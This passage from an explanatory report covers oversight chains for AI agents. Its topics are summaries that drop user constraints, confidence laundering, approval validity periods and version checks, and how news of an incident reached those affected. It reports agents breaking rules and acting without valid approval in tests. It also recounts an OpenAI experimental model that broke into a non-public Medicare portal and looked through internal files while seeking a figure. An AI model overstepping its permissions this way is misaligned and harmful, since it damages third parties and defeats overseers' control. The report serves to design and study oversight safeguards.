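The same researchers examined 269 instructions that real users had given coding agents in 44 sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what not to touch. Most of an overseer's instructions are of the last two kinds. An agent can often work out a feature missing from the summary by looking at the files it has already written, but nothing in those files shows that the user said to leave a folder alone.

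An agent does not always break a rule that its summary leaves out. In these runs, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started. An agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to restate it in the summary.

A sensible remedy is to store user constraints separately from the summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries in one set of tests kept only 17% of user constraints on average, whereas extracting and pinning the constraints separately preserved most of them. The same review suggests that rewriting does more damage than shortening. Software that replaced old material with placeholders and left the rest unchanged solved as many programming tasks as software that summarised, and cost less.

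Saving the full history is not enough. Salle and colleagues saved it to a file and told the agent where to find it, but task scores did not improve. This seems to conflict with Liu's result, but Liu put the record in front of the writer, while these agents had to decide to open the file. The tasks also differed, since much of what the coding agents needed was already in their project files, and the scores did not measure whether they still knew the rules. For an oversight chain, it is safer to make reading the original evidence part of writing the record.

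### How a doubtful choice becomes a firm premise

Suppose an agent has to decide which of two databases is obsolete, and the evidence is almost evenly balanced. It picks one and issues a deletion request that looks exactly as it would if the agent had been certain. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect *confidence laundering*. The request, answer or data field that records a choice doesn't show how uncertain the choice was, so the next stage trusts it more than it should. The official format of the report on the Chinese ship made it seem more credible in much the same way.

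A confidence score helps only a little. If the agent attaches "60%" to its request, the next stage learns that there is a risk but not what to do about it. Someone should ask the user if the instruction was ambiguous, or look for more evidence if there was too little. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which preserved more information about uncertainty than a score or a written explanation in a small test with one model. However, this requires access to the model's internals, and a human overseer can't read the result. A short statement of what is uncertain and why is more practical for a chain that includes people.

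A record also needs to separate what someone observed from what the writer inferred. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined a widely used summariser that mixed the two, and the agent that continued the work could not tell them apart. Min and Chen traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary. Most of those entries had no support in the agent's tool outputs.

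A stored claim can lose the record of its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied agents that store facts from old conversations. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from an unconfirmed document, but only the user's statement would justify changing an address. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, some claims had more authority after storage than their source warranted.

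When the stored claim had no source, agents took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source within the sentence reduced the rate only to 40.5%, but a separate label for the claim's authority reduced it to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, in which a model assigned the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. This agrees with the result on stop labels and suggests that anything meant to control an action should be recorded in its own field instead of as a phrase in a paragraph.

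### Chains of people and chains of models

A message does not always become more confident as it is passed along. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 successive calls to a language model, each instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. A news article with 26 marked details kept about nine of them. Half of the hedged phrases were gone after one handoff, while the name of the city always survived.

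In another part of the study, ten versions of one text ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, scoring between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 handoffs, the models had made the tentative versions firmer and the assertive ones milder, and all scored close to 4.4. Both changes are bad for oversight, because a weak suspicion starts to sound more certain and a flat prohibition starts to sound like advice. The final reader can't tell which the original was. People who read the transmitted texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

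*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) found a different pattern in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and discussed them with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage, and the three that reached the end were all distorted.

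Speakers passed on their own view of the risk more reliably than the facts. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring points, and listeners moved their own opinions towards what they heard. As the messages got shorter, the share of negative statements grew. People therefore shifted the message towards what they already believed, whereas the language model made its tone more moderate. The comparison is loose, since the people were talking freely and the models were rewriting text on other subjects. Both effects could occur in a chain that includes people and models. For example, an analyst who distrusts a tool might pass on alarm with little evidence, and a summariser might then make the warning sound routine.

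Human chains can perform well. In a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, people left messages for the next player of an unfamiliar video game and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Each player had two lives and could pass on a route through the game. Liu adapted this design, but Liu's agents could not pass on a route. No one has yet tested people on Liu's worlds, so it is unclear whether people are better at writing such notes or had an easier task.

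### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

Intelligence agencies have long had to pass uncertain judgements to people who can't check them. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Likelihood* is how probable it is that something is true or will happen. *Confidence* is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. The directive assigns probability ranges to words for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. It also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

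Suppose two reviewers each think there is a 70% chance that the finance department still needs a database. One has studied three years of access logs, and the other has seen a single month. Both should report the same likelihood, but the second should report low confidence. An hour's further checking could change a low-confidence estimate a good deal, so checking is probably worthwhile. If confidence is high, more checking is unlikely to change the estimate, and the reader may as well decide on the 70%.

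Stated doubts can help readers if they are attached to the right claims. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers, who knew which answers were wrong, added hedges only to those, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct answers, and these misplaced hedges made people less inclined to believe them. A general disclaimer on every record would cause a similar problem because it casts equal doubt on correct and incorrect claims.

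### The same case in two records

The following invented case returns to the company whose AI agent wants to delete an old customer database. The reviewer has found signs that the finance department still uses it. A backup exists, but nobody has tested it. A poor handoff record might read:

> I reviewed the plan to delete the old customer database. It looks unused, and there is a backup. Finance may want to check the backup at some point, but this shouldn't hold up the clean-up. I'm fairly confident overall.

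A better record of the same findings would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | STOP. Do not delete the customer database. |
| Prerequisite | Finance restores the backup on a test server and confirms that it can open the 2019–2024 invoices. |
| Responsible authority | The finance data owner or a named deputy. Nobody else can lift the stop. |
| Fallback | Leave the database as it is and carry on with the rest of the clean-up. |
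| Judgement | Finance probably still needs the database (about 70%). |
| Confidence | Low. The estimate rests on one month of access logs, and nobody has tried to open the backup. |
| Sources and times | Access log for April, read on 4 May at 8:40. List of backup files, read at 8:50. Reviewer finished the record at 9:00. |
| Dissent | The database administrator thinks the database is unused, because every login in April came from an automatic report. |

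The poor record turns the condition into something finance may want to do "at some point", and its last sentence doesn't make clear what the writer is confident about. It also states as fact the administrator's opinion that the database is unused, and omits the reviewer's disagreement. A quick audit might miss these faults because the record does mention the backup and the finance department.

The dissent entry in the better record gives the reader something to investigate. If every login came from an automatic report, finance can check whether anyone reads it. That may settle the matter faster than another month of logs. The times show how old the evidence is, and the company would need them to set a validity period for any later approval.

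The agent's software could also read the stop status directly and block the deletion while the stop is in force. The deletion would then stay blocked even if the agent misread the record or a summariser left out the stop. The free-text entries would remain for people, who need the reasons to judge whether the stop makes sense.

### What longer records cost

The better record has about 130 words and the poor one has 37. The difference is trivial for a single case, but in a queue it can lead to much longer waits. In the earlier example, a reviewer who took three minutes per request and received 16 an hour had an average time to a decision of 15 minutes. If longer records add half a minute to each review, the reviewer can clear only about 17 requests an hour, and the average rises to about 53 minutes, long enough for some decisions to be out of date.

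This calculation assumes that everyone reads everything and that the extra detail saves no time elsewhere. A reader who would otherwise have to find the access log or telephone the administrator might finish sooner with the longer record. The order of the fields also helps, because someone who only needs to know whether the deletion may go ahead can stop after the first line, and the agent needs only the first four fields. The company can use the full record for actions that are hard to reverse and only those four fields for routine stops.

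A writer who works from the original evidence has to reread it each time, which could take hours in a long investigation. In Liu's results, the chain of notes lost almost nothing in worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives, so a summary of the last summary is probably adequate for a simple and settled matter. But when several shifts have worked on a problem without resolving it, at least one person should go back to the logs before writing the next handover.

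Forms also make it easy to answer carelessly. A reviewer in a hurry may write "medium" for every confidence level and "none" for every dissent, which makes a weak judgement look careful. It may be better to leave the confidence field optional but require a reason whenever someone fills it in.

Stop labels have a similar weakness. They take little effort to set, so a cautious writer may put one on anything doubtful. If most stops are unnecessary, people will start to override them by habit, as Central Command's officers reportedly did with warnings about old data. Requiring a prerequisite and a named authority for every stop discourages unnecessary ones somewhat, because the writer has to state what would end the stop and who must deal with it. Somebody must also lift the stop once finance has confirmed the backup, or it will keep blocking a deletion that has become harmless.

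## Setting how long an approval stays valid

Suppose the finance department restores the backup on 6 May, finds that it can open the old invoices, and lifts the stop on the customer database. The reviewer approves the deletion that afternoon, but the agent has other work and doesn't get to it until 20 May. By then, an accountant preparing for an audit has started using the database. The approval was right on 6 May, the record was complete, and nobody withdrew the approval, but deleting the database now would destroy something the company needs.

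Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem: a program checks a condition, and the condition changes before the program acts on the result. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives an example from insurance. An agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves a claim at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Nobody broke a rule, but the payment now needs a senior review that it hasn't had.

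An organisation can shorten this gap but not remove it, because decisions take time to make and deliver. It therefore has to decide how long an approval lasts and what ends it early.

### Counting from the observation

*Approved Too Late* counts an approval's age from the observation it rests on, not from when the approver signs. In the handoff record from 4 May, the reviewer finished writing at 9:00 but relied on an access log for April. At 9:05, an approval based on that log would look five minutes old, although its newest evidence was more than three days old and would not include a login on 2 May.

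Network engineers have a measure for this, the *age of information*, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced in 2012, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). The survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as:

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the present time, and u(t) is when the source generated the newest update that has arrived. Reopening the April log on 10 May doesn't make the evidence fresher, because u(t) is still 30 April.

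Old information is often still correct. *Information Latency* (2026) mentions a refinement, the *age of incorrect information*, which measures how long the receiver's belief has been wrong. In a database like the one behind the Minab strike, two records may both be ten years old, but one site has become a school and the other is still a barracks. Only the first record has a high age of incorrect information. An overseer wants to know this age, but needs a new observation to find out that a belief is wrong. A validity period therefore has to rely on the age of the evidence and an estimate of how quickly the facts change.

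### How quickly approvals expired in simulations

*Approved Too Late* measured the problem in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a network of connected devices and a program that assigns jobs to servers. In each, a controller proposes an adjustment and a guard has to approve it. For each proposal, the researchers used a simple rule to judge the same adjustment twice, first against the system's state at the time of the proposal and then against its state some steps later. Eight steps would be a two-second approval delay in a system that acts every quarter of a second.

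After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job-assignment system and 48.4% in the device network. These figures include both adjustments that had become acceptable and those that had stopped being acceptable. Of the adjustments that were acceptable when the guard approved them, 3.4% to 24.7% were unacceptable eight steps later, depending on the system.

The effect of longer delays differed between systems. In two of them, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and the share hardly rose after that. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Cutting the delay from eight steps to two would therefore have helped in the marketplace but made almost no difference in the other two systems, so an organisation should measure how the facts it relies on change before it spends money on faster approvals.

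### A validity period based on distance and speed

The study's remedy is to give each approval its own period of validity, which the researchers call a *validity horizon*. Suppose an adjustment to the device network is acceptable as long as packet loss, the share of messages that never arrive, stays at or below 0.10. Let m be the distance between current packet loss and this limit. If packet loss can change by at most b per step, it can change by at most K × b in K steps. It is certain to stay within the limit if K × b ≤ m, so the approval is safe for up to m / b steps.

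Nobody usually knows the largest possible change, so the rule replaces b with a running average of recent changes:

validity horizon = distance to the limit / recent change per step

If packet loss is 0.06 and has been changing by about 0.01 per step, the horizon is (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.01, or four steps. An approval that takes eight steps to arrive is too old, so the system refuses it and uses a fallback. At a packet loss of 0.02, the horizon would be eight steps and the same approval would just pass. The rule also caps the horizon so that a brief period of little change doesn't make an approval valid almost indefinitely.

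This rule cut the share of approvals that expired before use from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. A guard could achieve the same by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers also measured the device network's performance, using a score where closer to zero is better. With no check on age, 24% of approvals expired and the average score was −960. A fixed deadline lowered the score to −1,200. A rule based only on the distance to the limit prevented all expiry but scored −1,050. The full rule also prevented all expiry and kept the score at −960.

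That is a good result, but the researchers measured performance in only one of the five systems, all of which were simulations. In the main test, the same simple rule issued the approvals and later judged them, so there were no mistaken approvals like those a live AI guard would produce. Nobody has yet tested the validity rule on an AI guard's own approvals.

The rule can also fail when change is abrupt, because its running average gives the newest change a weight of only one tenth. Suppose packet loss has been moving by 0.002 per step and suddenly starts rising by 0.02. After the first such step, the average is still only 0.0038. If packet loss is then 0.06, the rule keeps the approval valid for about ten steps, unless the cap is lower, but the network will reach its limit in two. When the value is moving away from the limit, the rule makes the approval expire too early, because it counts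 the size of each change but not its direction.

It also needs a number with a limit, such as disk space, spending or an error rate. It doesn't suit a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone needs an old database, because there is no distance to a limit to measure.

### Four ways to end an approval

For facts of that kind, and for most approvals by people, an organisation has four main choices.

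| Choice | What ends the approval | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The clock | A change before the time is up |
| Expiry on a change of facts | A recorded change to something the approval relied on | A change that nobody records |
| Version numbers | A version different from the one the approver saw | Facts that have no version number |
| Fresh check at the moment of action | A failed check just before the action | A change between the check and the action, unless both happen in a single step |

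**Fixed expiry** is the simplest method, and an organisation can base the period on how quickly the facts change. If changes happen at random, averaging r per hour, the chance of at least one within T hours is 1 − e^(−rT), which is roughly r × T when r × T is small. An organisation that accepts a risk p of acting on changed facts can therefore set the period at about p / r. If the facts change once every ten hours on average, an approval can last half an hour at a 5% risk, or six minutes at a 1% risk.

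No single period suits every case. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, point out that a short period rejects approvals that followed careful review, while a long one lets quick edits through. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that a time-limited permission may also outlast the task it was for or expire halfway through. They suggest limiting permissions by number of uses and by task as well as by time.

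**Expiry on a change of facts** avoids both problems if the software has a record of what the approver relied on. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, the software lists every fact, rule and authority behind a decision. A change to anything on the list cancels the approval, and unrelated events don't affect it. When the insurance estimate rises to $7,200, the software holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. If the estimate later returned to $4,800, the old approval would stay cancelled, because something had happened that the approver didn't know about.

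In a scripted test with 42 cases, later events invalidated 15 approvals. The software stopped 14 of the approved actions in time and reversed the other afterwards. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the test shows that the design works as specified but not that it works better than other ways of rechecking.

This method depends on the quality of the record. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three separate problems in an insurance application as "one material issue". If the record keeps only the summary, the software cannot compare it with the facts. The method also depends on someone reporting the change. At Minab, the analyst's remarks never reached the target database, so a target approval with this kind of expiry would have stayed in force.

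**Version numbers** make changes easier to detect. Each time a file, plan or record changes, its number goes up, and the approval records the number the approver saw. Zhang and colleagues showed why this is needed with a coding agent that ran several sessions at once. One session asked for permission to change a file. While it waited, another session got permission and changed the same file. The first session's approval then came through, and since nobody had revoked it, the software overwrote the newer work.

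That was a single live run, so the researchers followed it with 300 controlled cases. Without a version check, all 160 outdated approvals overwrote newer work. With one, the software blocked all 160 and carried out the other 140, which were current or had been approved again. The researchers defined an outdated approval as one with an old version number, so the perfect score confirms only that the check works, not that every new version is a good reason to refuse an earlier approval.

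It helps to keep more than one counter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates an *authority epoch*, which changes when the agent's overall powers change, from an *authorization-basis version*, which covers the conditions for a particular action. For example, a trading agent queues an order approved under epoch 41. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42, and the system refuses the queued order. In the database example, the epoch would change if the company took away the agent's right to delete anything, and the basis version would change if someone logged in to this one database. With a single counter, every login to any database would cancel all of the agent's approvals.

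**A fresh check at the moment of action** has to cover the approval as well as the facts. If a reviewer withdraws permission to publish a piece of software, a check of its version number will still pass because the software hasn't changed. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore lists several things to recheck immediately before an important action, including the item itself, the current policy, whether anyone has revoked the authority, and whether the agent has already used the approval.

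Limiting how many times an approval can be used matters because an agent that gets no answer may try again. An approved refund could then go out twice, even though the approval was still current. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) allows each approval to be used once, for one target and value, so a second attempt can't reuse it.

A program also has to check that the same approval is both live and for the current version. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which someone approves version 7 of a request, the request changes to version 8, and someone approves version 8 and then withdraws that approval. If the program checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current version, it finds the version 7 approval and the withdrawn version 8 approval. Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers version 8.

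Even a thorough check can miss an approval that lapses between the check and the change. This happened in Santos-Grueiro's tests, which used separate services for approvals and for the records being changed. Checking both just before the change caught only the approvals that had already lapsed. The software therefore has to check and act in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Before deleting a database, for example, it could block new logins, check the log and the approval, and only then delete.

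When separate services hold the approval and the data, it is hard to check the approval and carry out the action together as one step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a pass for a single action, which expires after a short time. If the approval is withdrawn during that time, the action may still go ahead. An extremely short time limit doesn't work, because actions can't finish before the pass expires. In one test with sixteen requests running at once, the typical delay between issuing and using a pass was about a third of a second, and almost no action finished within a limit of a tenth of a second.

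### When another agent spends the budget first

An approval can also go out of date because of other approvals. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to spend 1 credit, and the software refers the request to a person. While the person considers it, a second agent spends 1 credit, which brings the total to 10. The person then approves the first request. If the software acts on that approval, the team will have spent 11 credits.

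The two agents may be paying from different accounts, so ordinary checks for clashing edits don't detect a conflict. A recheck at the end catches the problem and refuses the payment, but the person's time is wasted and the first agent has lost its place to one that asked later. Peng and Wu therefore compare rechecking with two ways of protecting a request during the review. A *hold* makes other requests for the same budget wait until the person decides. A *reservation* sets the credit aside, so the software can refuse the second agent immediately.

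In Peng and Wu's test, every request awaiting approval competed with another request for the same budget. Rechecking never let the team overspend, but it invalidated every waiting approval. Holds and reservations preserved all of them. With up to eight teams, all three methods let every unrelated payment go through during the one-second review. With 64 teams, only 18% went through under rechecking, 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. Some of this slowness comes from the prototype, but protecting approvals also delays unrelated payments when many approvals are pending.

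A second test simulated 256 purchases with shared budgets and stock. Peng and Wu set up two existing governance tools to check budget, stock and approvals before each purchase took effect. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, about 13 of 72 completed purchases relied on outdated permission, and with Omnigent about 41 of 108 did. Peng and Wu's own system completed about 71 purchases, all valid. The test was a script without a language model, and the two existing tools might have done better if they had been connected to the database differently.

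Reservations suit things a company can count and set aside, such as money, stock or computing capacity. They are less useful for the customer database, since a company can't reserve the fact that nobody needs it. Reservations also need their own expiry time, because a budget request that nobody decides on would otherwise keep the money reserved indefinitely.

### What agent software ties an approval to

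Santos-Grueiro examined what happens to an approval in five widely used products for building or running agents, based on their code or documentation in October 2026.

| Software | What it ties the approval to, or rechecks |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval component | The position of the waiting action in a list; it does not look again at the approval policy or outside facts |
| OpenHands software kit | The waiting actions as a group; it does not look again either |
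| OpenAI Agents SDK | The identity of the request and a fingerprint of its details |
| Claude Code | The documentation describes rechecking where a file path leads when the agent opens the file |
| Codex | The documentation does not state what a one-time approval covers |

The fingerprint in OpenAI's kit is a short code computed from the details of the request, so changing the details changes the code. This helps ensure that the agent does what the person approved. Like the saved requests in *Agent-First Tool API*, the fingerprint fixes the action but not the circumstances. None of the five, as Santos-Grueiro describes them, checks every fact a person might have based an approval on.

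Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security notices about approval flaws in three agent products. The makers have since fixed these flaws. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. An expiry time would not have prevented those twelve, so a company should first make sure that each approval specifies the exact action it covers. The notices can't show how common either fault is, especially as 13 of them concern one product.

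An agent told to check its approval before acting may still act without a valid one. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and the researcher altered one of these during the task. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without valid permission.

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Able to look up the status |
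|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider declined some of the requests. Without a signal, the agent had no way to notice some changes, so the first column partly reflects the design of the test. In the last column, which is more informative, GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in only 12, and Qwen in none. An agent that can check its approval often won't, which is a good reason to put the check in the software that carries out the action.

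Work doesn't have to stop when that software refuses an action. In a related test, agents had to publish a bug fix, and their instructions named a separately approved test site to use if they lost permission for the live one. When that permission was withdrawn without notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet agents used the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

### What strict approvals cost

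A strict check also blocks harmless actions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, approvals were tied to the version of a whole record, and the software refused 16 changes because of an edit to a field the agent had never read. When 16 requests for the same record ran at once, the first change made the other requests' version number out of date, so all 15 failed. Tying approvals only to the relevant facts let through all nine harmless changes that a counter for the entire service had blocked.

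A list of facts that is too short is also dangerous, because a change to anything missing from it goes unnoticed. The sources in the reviewer's record are a sensible starting point. The reviewer can then add anything else that would have changed the decision, such as a plan by the auditors to use the database.

Each refusal may also send another request to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that a single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests. Users who tire of them click "always allow", and the resulting permissions keep growing because current products have no systematic way to shrink them. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that renewed requests can lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals. A short validity period could therefore leave an organisation with more outdated permissions than a moderate period would.

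If approvals expire too soon, repeat reviews can overwhelm the reviewer. In the earlier example, a reviewer who can clear 20 requests an hour receives 16, and the average time to a decision is 15 minutes. Suppose an approval must come within half an hour of the agent submitting its evidence. About 14% of requests would take longer and need another review. These repeat reviews lengthen the queue, which makes more requests expire. If returning requests arrive as randomly as new ones, the reviewer can make at most about 14 timely decisions an hour, fewer than the 16 new requests, so the backlog grows without limit. With a limit of one hour, the average time to a decision would rise only to about 17 minutes.

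The company can avoid much of this by having the software collect the evidence again when the reviewer opens the request, so that it is only a few minutes old when the reviewer decides, however long the request has waited. Reviewers can also state in advance which changes matter. If the insurance estimate rose from $4,800 to $4,900, the payout would still be below the limit, and the software could renew the approval without asking anyone.

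For the customer database, the reviewer's approval on 6 May could carry these terms:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete the old customer database, once. |
| Evidence | Access log up to 18:00 on 5 May; backup restored and opened by finance on 6 May. |
| Ends immediately if | Anyone logs in apart from the automatic report, the backup changes, or finance or the reviewer withdraws consent. |
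| Ends in any case | 18:00 on 8 May. |
| Check before deletion | Block new logins, confirm that none of these events has happened, then delete. |
| If the approval has ended | Keep the database and show the reviewer what has changed. |

The software can detect a login or a new version of the backup, so the time limit is mainly for changes it can't detect, such as an accountant's plan to use the database next week. If such a plan comes up about once every 60 days, and a 5% risk of missing one is acceptable, an approval can stay valid for three days from the oldest piece of evidence. Under that limit, the deletion on 20 May would not have gone ahead. The software can detect a withdrawal only if the reviewer's message has reached the place where it looks.

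## Sending a changed judgement to the party that acts

A validity period limits how long an agent can rely on an old approval, but a reviewer who withdraws an approval usually wants the agent to stop at once. The withdrawal has to reach whoever can act on it. OpenAI had a similar task in 2026, when it needed to tell an Australian government agency that one of its AI agents had broken into a public website. Almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in Australia's parliament in November, show where the news was delayed.

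### How news of the Medicare breach travelled

The agency Services Australia publishes online statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the company's statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model struggled to find the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of the site and looked through internal files there. Services Australia didn't know this and kept the site running. It wrongly judged the site to be secure, and OpenAI was able to correct that judgement.

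Information Age reports these events in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 am on 10 September, the team emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email at 2:12 pm the next day. They began validating the claim on Monday 14 September, confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The responsible minister's advisers heard about the breach on 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September.

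| Step | Time taken | Share of the total | Share of the time after OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | 59% | – |
| Internal record to email | 29 days | 31% | 75% |
| Email to mailbox sweep | 35.5 hours | 1.6% | 4% |
| Mailbox sweep to portal offline | 4.2 days | 4.5% | 11% |
| Portal offline to prime minister's office | About 4 days | 4% | 10% |

These figures assume midday for 12 August and 19 September because the timeline gives no exact hour for either date. About 90% of the delay came before OpenAI sent anything. The mailbox, which attracted much of the criticism, accounts for less than 2%. The last step did not affect the security of the portal, which was already offline, but it delayed any decision that only ministers could make.

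Sources disagree on several dates, though a difference of a few days would not change the overall account. Most reports, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, put the break-in on 18 June. Time zones probably explain the disagreement, since it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco at the time. They also affect the 84 days before notification reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Measured in one time zone, the gap was just under 83 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, while the company says only mid-August.

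The date of the first reply is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) repeats a Guardian report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. According to the tabled documents, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI on 16 September, and Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. The directorate also helped schedule a call with OpenAI's security team for 22 September, which may be the contact the Guardian meant.

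### Waiting for the full facts

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI first attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* covers the testimony of Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, but had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

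OpenAI didn't need a complete account to give Services Australia a reason to investigate. The agency had its own logs and testers, and it confirmed the vulnerability within about four days of reading the email, including a weekend. OpenAI's original caution had some merit, though, because a company that reports every suspicion will send many false alarms, and recipients will learn to ignore them.

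Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Australia may also make prompt notice compulsory. Its government accepted a review's recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties, but that the length of the reporting period is unclear. With a three-day limit and every other step unchanged, the news would have reached the prime minister's office about 12 days after OpenAI recorded it internally, instead of 38.

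### Sending a correction or having the recipient look it up

An overseer can *push* a correction by sending it to every person and program that relies on the old judgement, but this requires knowing who and what they are. The acting party can instead *look up* the current judgement in an agreed place before it acts. The overseer then doesn't need to know who relies on the judgement, but the acting party has to remember to check.

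Services Australia didn't suspect that anything had changed, so it had no reason to check, and only sending it the change could have worked. An agent about to delete a database, by contrast, has an obvious moment to check whether its approval has been withdrawn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents often skipped such a check, so the software that carries out the deletion should do it instead. If the deletion takes an hour, a check at the start can't catch a later withdrawal, so the company needs to send the withdrawal to the software while it runs or make the software check again before each batch of records.

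Checking for messages at regular intervals also adds delay. If messages arrive at random times and someone checks once a day, a message waits 12 hours on average and 24 at most. OpenAI's email waited 35.5 hours, so either the check on 10 September missed it or nobody checked that day. An organisation that relies on daily checks should record each one.

### A named recipient or a shared inbox

Albanese, the prime minister, objected to the mailbox as well as the delay. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, admitted that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Hoaxes can distract staff from serious messages. The opening lines of OpenAI's email, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, presented the matter as a security vulnerability that OpenAI had identified. Someone skimming the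 inbox could have mistaken this notice of an intrusion for an ordinary bug report.

OpenAI also had better contacts. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

A named recipient removes doubt about who should deal with a message, but people go on holiday and change jobs. A shared inbox keeps working when they do, but each reader may assume that a colleague has replied. Writing to a role, such as the duty security officer, is usually better, with one person on duty at a time and the message forwarded automatically to a second if the first hasn't replied within, say, half an hour. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock operations centre, but in the published timeline its analysts joined the validation only on Monday night, three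 days after the sweep.

The recipient bears much of the responsibility for making sure a warning is read promptly. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and a sender with that many to contact will tend to use whatever addresses those organisations publish. An organisation can help by publishing an address that someone reads at weekends.

### Recalling every copy

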